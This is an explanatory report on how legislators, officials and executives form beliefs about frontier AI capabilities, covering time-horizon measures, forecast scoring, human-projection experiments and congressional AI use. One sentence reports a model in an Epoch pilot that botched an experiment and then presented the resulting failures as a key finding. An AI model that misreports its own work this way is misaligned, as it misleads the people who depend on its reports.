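# How non-technical decision makers form beliefs about frontier AI capabilities

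## What decision makers have to judge, and how their estimates can be scored

People with no technical training in artificial intelligence make many of the decisions about it. A legislator votes on safety rules for developers, an official buys software for a ministry, an executive chooses which work to give an AI system, and a board member approves the budget. They act on their beliefs about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In late 2026, these include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Decision makers can underestimate or overestimate what these models can do, and either error can lead to a bad decision.

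Hardly any decision maker could test such a model properly. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, describes its evaluation process in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It connects the model to software tools, tunes the set-up on practice tasks, launches about a thousand runs, and has several people check the suspicious ones for cheating. This usually takes at least one to two weeks, and it relies on earlier work in which METR paid skilled professionals to do most of the same tasks while being timed.

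Some evidence is unavailable to outsiders, however patient they are. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to internal information, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take much of the support for them on trust.

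Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, called this position the novice/expert problem, in which a layperson hears two specialists contradict each other and knows too little about the field to choose between them. Goldman compares the layperson to a juror who did not see the crime but can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, distinguishes judging the issue from judging the people who testify, and calls the former "extremely unpromising" because the experts' training gives them an advantage. For AI, judging the people means asking what they had access to, what they stand to gain and how accurate their earlier statements turned out to be.

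### Four kinds of claim

"AI is more advanced than people think" can mean at least four things, and different evidence bears on each.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do now | This model finds the errors in a 50-page contract. | A test on contracts with known errors |
| What models will do by a given date | By 2030 a model will complete eight-hour software tasks four times out of five. | The same test, run in 2030 |
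| What AI achieves in an organisation | With AI, our claims department will handle a fifth more cases. | A comparison with similar departments that do without it |
| How dangerous AI is | Models like this one make a serious cyberattack more likely. | No single test: it depends on the model's behaviour, its users and the defences |

A decision maker can easily be right about one of these and wrong about another. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement for the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, reports that the model scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath. FrontierMath is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks used to score and compare models. Its problems are like those a mathematics PhD student might spend several days on. An executive who read this and concluded that the model is extraordinarily good at hard mathematics would be right.

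Suppose the executive then planned to replace research staff with it. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested something close to this. They gave leading models routine work from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and graded the results as they would grade an employee's. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, meeting 65% of the grading criteria on average, but the work on every task would have been returned for revision or rejected if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models.

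A manager whose firm has saved nothing with AI may be right about the firm but wrong to infer that the models are weak. Performance on one task also doesn't represent performance on all tasks. Hong and colleagues, for example, dropped simple chart-making from their test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Beliefs about when very capable models will arrive are also separate from beliefs about whether they will do good or harm. A person may expect them soon and think they will do good on balance, or expect them late and fear them. For this reason the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the US public, has separate questions about timing and effects. Superforecasters are people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The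 Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of those on the panel finished in the top 2% in a given year of a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They earned that record mainly on geopolitical questions, so how well it carries over to AI still has to be tested.

### Time horizons

Many arguments about the pace of AI turn on one measure, METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR takes a large set of tasks, mostly in software, estimates how long each takes a human expert, and records how often the model succeeds. It then fits a curve to the results. If *h* is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time and *t* is the length of some other task, the curve has the form

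log odds of success = *b* × (log *h* − log *t*)

where *b* expresses how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At *t* = *h* the odds are even. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the odds reach four to one.

An eight-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with that horizon may still be unable to do an employee's day of work, because METR compares its tasks to what a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge could do, and most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. Even within software, the figure is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and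 had mixed results on the rest.

The measure is also much less exact than a point on a chart suggests. The newsletter Understanding AI noted that METR's confidence interval for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours. The same multiple can also represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

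### What the best models could do in autumn 2026

Scoring beliefs about AI capabilities requires evidence of what the systems can do. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities. Internal OpenAI figures from November show uneven performance. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents finish 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and do well at monitoring training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a trained model).

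METR found a similar split between work that a computer can check and work that calls for judgment. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress on some capabilities remains exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but when models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful. In its evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) placed the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on checkable tasks but thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

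Models do less well on paid work, but they are improving fast. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis. A model passes only if human judges find its work at least as good as a paid professional's (Center for AI Safety, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*). The best pass rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). The research firm SemiAnalysis built another benchmark, GDPx, to be hard, and it covers fields such as chip design, law and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3%, and notes that its score is held down by safety filters, which block some requests in biology and cybersecurity. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,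 repeated the Epoch test with the newest models, and none met the standard for employees.

So 98%, 65% and 19% are all fair scores for two closely related models. Which model is best also depends on the field. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra is ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index but behind it in software.

Specialists who know all these figures still disagree about what they imply. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) cited METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and argued that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Two weeks later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared an extrapolated 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours with OpenAI's records of its own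 work. The extrapolation was 133 times too long, which implies that the actual horizon was about 12 minutes.

A legislator who read both pieces would be like Goldman's juror, unable to redo either calculation, but could still see some useful facts. Cotra works at METR and had not seen the unredacted report. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, the company Cotra's argument relies on. To a fair extent, the two are describing different companies with different measures, and neither piece refutes the other.

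### Scoring an estimate

A probability for a definite event can be scored in two standard ways, but an opinion such as "AI is overhyped" cannot be scored because it could never turn out false.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated official gives a 70% probability to each of a hundred events, about seventy should happen. Calibration alone is a weak test, because someone who knows that half the events in a set will happen can say 50% every time and be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing the likely events from the unlikely ones.

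The Brier score also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average, over all forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 90% scores 0.9² = 0.81 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.01 and 0.16. The more confident forecast is therefore 0.15 better when the event happens and 0.45 worse when it does not. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, while a forecaster whose 90% events occur nine times in ten and whose 10% events occur once in ten averages 0.09.

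Shading an estimate for effect does not pay under this rule. If the event's real probability is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term is uncertainty that nobody can remove. The other term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so it is best to state what one believes.

Scores measure how good past estimates were. Bayes' rule gives how far a new piece of evidence should move an estimate. The rule is simplest in odds, where the new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

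Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a model can reliably summarise case files. The vendor's demonstration then goes well. Suppose also that a reliable model would do well 90% of the time, but an unreliable one would do well 60% of the time because the vendor picked the files. A good demonstration is therefore 1.5 times as likely from a reliable model, which moves the odds to 1.5 to 4, and the official's estimate should rise only to 27%. If the official's own staff had picked the files, an unreliable model might have done well just 15% of the time. The ratio would then be 6, the new odds 6 to 4, and the estimate 60%. The numbers are invented, but how much a good performance should raise the estimate depends heavily on who chose the test.

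The four kinds of claim differ in how easy they are to score. Claims about present capability are the easiest, because a researcher can ask a minister how likely a named model is to pass a given test and then run the test. Forecasts take years to resolve, and claims about results in an organisation need a fair comparison group. Claims about danger are the hardest to score. If one minister gives a 1% chance of an AI disaster next year, another gives 10%, and no disaster comes, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.01. The likelihood ratio between their views is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, so a year without a disaster is almost no evidence about which of them was right.

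Much of the research on beliefs about AI has no outcomes to score and compares groups instead. In spring 2026, for example, the LEAP panel estimated when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* were 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. The seven-year gap between experts and the public measures their disagreement, not the public's error. If the event comes in 2027, all three medians were too late, and if it comes in 2040, the superforecasters' median was furthest off. A median is also only the middle of a range, so someone whose median is 2037 may still give 2030 a fair chance. Two people with different information can also make different forecasts and both be well calibrated.

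Before the outcome is known, expertise is some reason to favour the experts' forecasts, but a limited one, because specialists also get forecasts wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR researcher describes software forecasts that looked much too cautious within weeks. Careless answers from the public do not obviously explain the gap between public and expert forecasts. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group systematically expected more AI progress than the other.

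## How people judge an AI system from a few successes and failures

Decision makers who cannot test a model have to infer what it can do from the few results they see. A minister's adviser might get a good summary of a long report from a chatbot, or a finance director might catch one adding up a column wrongly, but neither result comes from the work they have to make decisions about.

People constantly judge each other's abilities from a few successes and failures, mainly by considering how hard the tasks were. A job applicant who cannot work out 10% of 250 has probably not mastered corporate finance, and one who can explain a difficult tax ruling can probably do basic arithmetic. This works because people usually learn easy things before hard ones, but AI models did not learn in that order. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes a pattern familiar to many users, in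 which a model answers one question correctly and then gives a confident wrong answer to another that looks much the same.

### Human projection

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2025) uses the term "human projection" for the assumption that tasks easy or hard for people are also easy or hard for AI. In the first part of the paper's two-part model of human projection, an observer uses one number for the ability of a person or AI system and another for the difficulty of each task. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. As tasks get harder, a strong performer's success rate falls by a smaller proportion than a weak one's. A success on a hard task is therefore better evidence of high ability than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy task is better evidence of low ability than a failure on a hard one. Examiners score many school tests on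 the same assumptions.

The second part concerns where the observer gets the difficulty from. People know roughly how hard a task is for other people (*d*<sub>H</sub>) but not how hard it is for an AI system (*d*<sub>A</sub>), so they use a mixture:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ*d*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − λ)*d*<sub>A</sub>

Here λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At 1, the observer treats the system exactly like a person. A sensible observer would arrive at the same formula by starting from human difficulty and adjusting it with the available hints about the AI, and λ would be larger when the hints were vaguer. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore do not call projection a bias. It may be the best guess available to someone who knows little about AI, but it misleads whenever a task's difficulty for humans differs from its difficulty for the AI.

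### What one failure is worth

As an invented example, suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a system can handle routine casework, then sees it fail an easy task. A capable person would fail this task 2% of the time, and a poor one 40% of the time. If the official judges the system like a person, they will treat the failure as 20 times as likely to come from a poor system as from a capable one. By Bayes' rule, their belief that the system is capable then drops from 50% to about 5%.

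But in AI systems, this kind of slip may have little to do with skill at casework. Suppose an able system makes it 10% of the time and a poor one 12%. The ratio is then 5 to 6, and the official's belief that the system is able should fall only to about 45%. The mistake is the same in both calculations, and the results differ only because the official assumes different error rates for able and poor systems. Miscounting letters is a real example of such a slip. Dreyfuss and Raux mention that ChatGPT passed an MBA course in operations management but miscounted the letter "r" in "strawberry".

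The same reasoning can make people too optimistic. The official might instead watch the system solve a hard mathematics problem that an able person would solve 30% of the time and a less able one 1% of the time. Judging the system as if it were a person, the official would now think it 97% likely to be able to do casework. But if AI systems that can do casework solve the problem 60% of the time, compared with 50% for systems that can't, the right figure is about 55%.

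Someone who saw only GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score would expect too much of it as a researcher. If they had instead seen only the experiment it botched for Epoch AI, they might never guess that it could do the mathematics.

### The experiments with mathematics questions

To test whether people judge AI this way, Dreyfuss and Raux needed tasks of known difficulty. They gave 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test to adults on Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 answered 82% of the questions correctly, compared with 67% for the adults. It got about a fifth wrong at every level of difficulty, so how hard a question was for people barely predicted whether ChatGPT would get it right.

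The researchers then asked 911 people to predict ChatGPT's results and 222 others to predict those of a randomly chosen person. Participants solved ten questions themselves, estimated the chance that ChatGPT or the person had answered each one correctly, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. On average, they gave ChatGPT an 80% chance, which was almost exactly right. But they gave it about 90% on the easiest questions and 65% on the hardest, although its real success rate did not change with difficulty. An accurate average can therefore hide overestimates on easy tasks and underestimates on hard ones.

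For every 10-point rise in difficulty, participants' predictions fell by about 3 percentage points for ChatGPT and nearly 7 for a person. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about people, predictions fell at almost the same rate as they did for ChatGPT. Many participants may therefore have pictured ChatGPT as a person who is good at mathematics, rather than only partly projecting human difficulty onto it.

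In the next stage, participants gave their estimate for one hard question, saw how ChatGPT had done on a different question, and could then revise the estimate. A success on a hard question raised estimates more than a success on an easy one, by roughly 13 points given the gap in difficulty between the two sets. A failure on an easy question lowered estimates more than a failure on a hard one, by about 5 points. Difficulty may have mattered more for successes partly because the question participants were predicting was always hard, and so was more like the one in a hard success.

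Some people misjudge when to use an AI system even after seeing the results of many choices. In another experiment, participants divided 60 questions between people and an AI system and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. People got 78% of the easy questions right and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI got 66% of both, so the best plan was to give the AI only the hard ones. At the end, participants chose whether people or the AI should answer ten more questions of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing, and for the other 58 it was a "black box". In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI both kinds of question, compared with 15% in the black-box group, and 55% chose the best division, compared with 73%.

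Dreyfuss and Raux's model offers an explanation for why 60 results did not correct everyone. An observer who sums up the AI's ability in one number cannot conclude that it is better than people at one kind of task and worse at another. If it beats people on hard questions, the observer infers that its ability is higher and expects it to beat them on easy ones too. In the model, people who fully project therefore use the AI for everything or for nothing. Those who use it for nothing never see a result that could change their minds, so they keep avoiding it. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a theoretical paper, likewise argues that feedback does not fully remove misperceptions of what AI can do.

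The effect on full adoption is better supported than the effect on best choices. Raux (2024) registered the experiment as *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, planning for 300 to 320 participants and predicting that the human-like presentation would lead to more full adoption and fewer best choices. A first sample of 309 people showed the predicted effect on full adoption but not on best choices. Dreyfuss and Raux suspected that participants had misjudged which questions were hard for people, so they labelled the two kinds "grade school" and "high school" and ran the smaller sample of 117 people. The evidence for the effect on best choices comes from that sample alone. Even in the Morgan group, more than half found the best division, so many people can learn an unfamiliar pattern of strengths if they see enough of it.

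### A field experiment with parents

Outside the laboratory, people also judge mistakes by whether a person might have made them. The website ParentData.org has a chatbot called Dewey, which matches a parent's question to the closest entry in a set of answers that staff have checked. When Dewey fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question. Dreyfuss and Raux picked five pairs of real failures. In each pair, two users had asked the same thing and other parents rated the answers equally useless, but one misunderstanding was much more natural than the other. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mix-up, while a discussion of the best baby food brand is a bizarre one.

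The researchers showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two failures. The failures were natural for 451 of the parents and odd for the other 454. The odd failures reduced belief in Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the natural ones did, and trust by 75% more. Given a choice between a link to the chatbot and a link to parenting articles, 39% of the parents who saw odd failures chose the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw natural ones. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the odd-failure group (about 6 people) and 3.3% of the natural-failure group (about 15) used it. Because so few people did, the effect on real use is much less certain than the effect on beliefs.

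In this experiment, parents inferred more about Dewey from odd mistakes than from natural ones. Whether they inferred too much depends on how good Dewey is. Users rated most of its answers as highly useful, but a parent who had seen only five conversations could not have known that.

### Which results people connect

People can link two tasks for reasons other than difficulty. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied more broadly how people use a model's answer to one question to judge how likely it is to answer another correctly. They call the rule people follow the human generalization function. To measure it, they asked people on Prolific how likely an unnamed model was to get a question right, showed them its answer to a different question, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 such examples, with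 questions from 79 tasks ranging from law and college physics to puzzles designed to be hard for models.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the model's answer to one did not change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for instance, should not raise anyone's confidence in the model's arithmetic. In later rounds, the researchers therefore favoured pairs that were more likely to change beliefs, so the 19,000 examples contain more changes of mind than everyday use would. Wrong answers had more influence than right ones. The researchers predicted that, for random pairs, a wrong answer would change a belief 46% of the time and a right one 32%. For example, people who see a model get a basic question about colour wrong are more likely to change their minds about its ability in chemistry, but a right answer does not raise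 their opinion of that ability.

These habits are regular enough that BERT, a small, older language model, could learn them from the survey answers. Given one pair of questions that had changed beliefs and one that had not, it identified which was which about 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right did so 60% of the time.

People who judge models in consistent ways can still get more wrong answers from a more capable one. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that answer every arithmetic question correctly. The first can do nothing else, while the second can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn first. Users who see that the first model knows only arithmetic will use it only for that and get no wrong answers. Users who see the second model do multivariable calculus will probably trust it with all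 mathematics. If their questions are split equally among the three subjects, a third of the answers will be wrong.

To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared the beliefs people would form with the results of eight models, including GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. They scored the match at several settings, which differed in how heavily wrong answers counted. The lowest setting counted right and wrong answers equally, which suits a user who relies on a model whenever it seems more than 50% likely to be right. The highest counted a wrong answer 99 times as much as a right one, which suits a user who needs to be 99% sure. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight at the 50% setting (0.569) and the worst at the 99% setting (0.379). Its good answers seem to give people confidence that carries over to questions it gets wrong, which does more harm when mistakes are serious.

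The reversal is small, though. The best score at the 99% setting was 0.392, by a much weaker model called Alpaca. It may matter more that all eight scores were low. When wrong answers count that heavily, the score is close to the average doubt people have about questions the model gets wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 therefore means that, on those questions, people would on average put the chance that the model was right at just over 60%. The beliefs in this comparison are also BERT's estimates of what people would think after seeing one answer. The study did not test what people would trust these eight models with after, say, a week of use.

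### Newer models and later experiments

Models have improved greatly since ChatGPT 3.5 and GPT-4, and what is hard for people may now be a better guide to what is hard for AI. Some evidence supports this, at least for whole types of task. *HUME* (2025) compared people and models on 19 combinations of task and language and found an average rank correlation of 0.52, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. For GPT-5 it was 0.47. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026), which uses six cognitive tasks designed for children, also found that the same tasks tended to be hard for both people and models, and that larger models resembled people more.

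Within a single type of task, how hard people find a question is a much poorer guide to how well a model will do on it. In *LEVANTE-bench*, people did relatively better than models on addition and relatively worse on fractions. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists words, such as "data" and "papa", that over 80% of people found in word puzzles and models missed more than 92% of the time. For models that grade pupils' short answers, *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found no reliable link between the questions human graders disagree on and the questions models grade badly. An executive's sense that negotiating a merger is harder than booking a room may apply reasonably well to AI, but one absurd mistake is weak evidence about anything except that kind of mistake.

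It is less clear whether people still react as strongly to mistakes on easy tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected them to, but mostly found otherwise in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, where a success was worth 50 cents. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 after failures on hard ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

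This only partly conflicts with the earlier work. Participants' expectations of how useful AI would be to them did fall more after easy failures, though the difference was significant only on a one-sided test. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI also bid clearly less after five easy failures than after five hard ones. Participants saw ten results in order of difficulty, plus a summary, so the pattern was easy to spot. Someone who can see that a tool fails on simple diagrams and manages complex ones has less need to guess its abilities from how hard the tasks are for humans. In Dreyfuss and Raux's terms, better hints should mean a smaller λ.

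People can also learn too slowly. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, had 240 US adults work with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about pictures. After every answer, participants estimated the assistant's accuracy again. Their estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule required, given how much they had earlier said one right or wrong answer would change their beliefs. Beliefs also carried over between tasks, so someone who ended one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with one 3 to 4 points higher.

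Biswas and colleagues count any spillover between tasks as an error. This seems too strict, because a person who knows nothing about a system can reasonably learn a little about its ability at one task from its work on another. Their result on slow learning is compatible with human projection, because the benchmark treats every answer within a task as equally informative and so cannot detect a strong reaction to one especially silly mistake. An official could easily give up on a system after one such mistake and then be slow to notice fifty good answers.

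### Do executives and legislators reason the same way?

None of these experiments sampled people in power. The participants were adults on Prolific who judged school mathematics, parenting advice or diagrams, mostly for small bonuses. Dreyfuss and Raux cite research in which very large payments had little effect on errors of this kind, so higher stakes alone would probably not change the results much.

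Their model gives some reason to expect similar behaviour from decision makers. In it, projection comes from a lack of information about AI, and a legislator who knows tax law well may know no more about language models than a parent on Prolific does. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that researchers, policymakers and lay users all hold informal theories of how these systems work, sometimes alongside technical ones. Lin gives the example of rules from two academic publishers, which tell authors that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. Lin objects that this treats such thinking as something a system either has or lacks, when performance varies by task. Professionals can therefore write an all-or-nothing view of AI into policy. But Lin did not measure how common such views are among policymakers, and the publishers' rules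 don't show how the people who wrote them would react to a particular success or failure.

Experience with AI may weaken projection. Raux predicted in the study's registration that the human-like presentation would matter less to people who knew AI well, and the exploratory result from Anthis and colleagues is consistent with that prediction. But familiarity can also make people more optimistic. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people with higher AI literacy scores expected the assistant to be more accurate before they had seen it do anything.

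Decision makers also see a different selection of results. In most of these experiments, researchers chose the examples and made clear which answers were right. An executive is more likely to see successes that a supplier picked, and a legislator may hear about a failure only because it was absurd enough to retell. Projection makes people read too much into successes on hard tasks and failures on easy ones, so this selection probably makes decision makers' errors larger than the participants'. But an executive can ask staff to try the system on fifty real cases of the work in question, so that nobody has to guess how it will do from its results on other tasks.

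## Learning from personal use and workplace trials

A legislator who uses a chatbot every day, or an agency that runs a trial, has evidence that no company or newspaper selected. That evidence can still mislead because the tool may be an old or free version, the tasks may be easy, and the user may be inexperienced. Usually, nobody measures how the same work would have gone without AI.

### Chatbots in Congress

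Experience with AI varies widely within the US Congress. In *Can Congress Use AI?*, Tews (2026) interviewed Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that trains congressional staff. Wilson said that, as of June 2026, the House allowed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, and the Senate allowed all but Claude. Each member decides how much their own office may use AI, and some have banned it completely. Wilson still meets many aides who have never written a prompt.

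Other offices use chatbots constantly. Washington Post reporters interviewed more than two dozen lawmakers and aides for *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Senator Tommy Tuberville asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives. While working on a housing bill, Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity was buying up family homes. Aides use the tools to draft amendments, sort letters from constituents and write questions for hearings, and one subcommittee had AI suggest the witnesses. An aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna pasted a summary into the public record of a defence bill with the words "Claude responded" still in it.

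Tuberville likened ChatGPT to an expert but added, "You don't know whether or not they're 100 percent correct." People who ask about an unfamiliar subject can tell whether an answer is clear, but they often can't tell whether it is true. Suppose one answer in ten contains a serious mistake and the user notices a quarter of these mistakes. The user sees a mistake in 2.5% of answers and thinks mistakes are a quarter as common as they are. The same person would catch more mistakes in their own speciality, and might wrongly conclude that the chatbot is weakest there.

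Members may also know AI mainly through their aides. Representative Cleo Fields does not use it, but Fields's press secretary says it saves three or four hours a week. What aides learn about AI also depends on which product they use. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and about half are now in use. Copilot has a built-in rule against criticising parties or politicians, so its refusal to write an attack line does not show an aide whether the underlying model could write one. House guidance also forbids entering constituents' personal information into chatbots, so aides who follow it cannot try them on much of their casework.

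Nobody knows how common each of these experiences is. According to First Branch Forecast's *CRS, AI, and Congress's Information Problem*, reliable data on congressional staff are scarce, partly because staff are under some pressure not to answer surveys.

### The test of AI bill summaries

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), the nonpartisan research arm of Congress, ran a more formal test. It writes the bill summaries on Congress.gov, but the twelve analysts who do this cannot keep up, so thousands of bills have no summary or get one late. In March 2024, CRS's interim director, Robert Newlen, hoped to use AI for the job "soon", according to FedScoop's *Congressional Research Service looking at AI for bill summaries*.

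The Congressional Research Service (CRS) and a team from the Library of Congress had six language models produce 3,000 summaries of about 1,000 bills. Fewer than 3% were fit for publication, which required accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity. Newlen (2026) reported the result to a Senate subcommittee in May in *Fiscal 2027 Budget Request*, and Karen Donfried, who now directs CRS, presented it to a House committee on June 25.

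FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) described the lawmakers as "stunned", and Representative Julie Johnson warned against "a false sense of security" about AI's accuracy. Others nodded as if they had expected the figure. In extracts published by the Committee on House Administration, Donfried told one member that offices should come to CRS first because they could not rely on AI models for accurate analysis.

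The models were probably about two years old by then. First Branch Forecast's *Mix and Match* notes that Donfried's written testimony dates the tests to fiscal 2024 (October 2023 to September 2024). It adds that CRS used free versions of popular products and that Donfried said little else about the method. Newlen's testimony does not name the six models either. FedScoop reports that testing went on for two years, so the models could have been somewhat newer, but Newlen's remarks in March 2024 fit the earlier date.

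If that date is right, the result should hardly change a legislator's estimate of the frontier models of 2026, because models from early 2024 would have failed whether or not today's can write a good summary.

Even for the old models, the total doesn't show how each one performed. If the six wrote 500 summaries each, none can have done well, because even a model that wrote every acceptable summary would have passed less than 18% of the time. But one may have been far better than the rest. Legis1's *Library of Congress Budget Hearing Spotlights Cybersecurity Gaps* reports that Newlen told a budget hearing of "some models successful, some not".

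A pass rate also counts a summary with one wrong sentence the same as a useless one. Summarizing a bill is harder than it sounds, because the summary has to explain how the bill would change existing law. But neither Newlen nor the reports of the hearing give the share of analysts' own first drafts that would pass, or the time an analyst would need to correct an AI draft. The correction time may matter most to an agency with a backlog.

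In *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Wilson objected in particular to the standard set by Newlen, who had said that CRS could not afford a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson replied that no AI system can meet a rule of "100 percent accuracy or nothing". Such a rule is reasonable for text that goes straight to the public, but it makes much less sense for a draft that an analyst will check.

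Newer models would not necessarily pass, though. In autumn 2026, even the best models fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee's work. CRS has meanwhile turned to smaller uses of AI, such as identifying the bills that are about to reach a vote. For fiscal 2027, it planned a 12-month comparison of ChatGPT, Claude, Google AI, Perplexity and Copilot, according to Legis1. At the current pace of releases, some of the models tested will be out of date before the comparison ends.

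### What developers believed and what METR measured

The press secretary's estimate that AI saves three or four hours a week depends on a guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. METR tested such guesses in software development, using models that are now old.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 experienced programmers and paid them $150 an hour. The developers had worked on the large public software projects in the study for an average of five years. They listed tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, the developer could choose any tool, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet,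 which were among the leading models at the time.

The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They recorded their screens and reported their time, including time spent on changes after a colleague's review. Setting the list of tasks in advance avoided a weakness of earlier studies, which counted lines of code or finished pieces of work. AI can raise both counts even when developers don't get more done, because the code gets longer or people split their work into smaller pieces.

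The table applies the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Source of the figure | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | 62 |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

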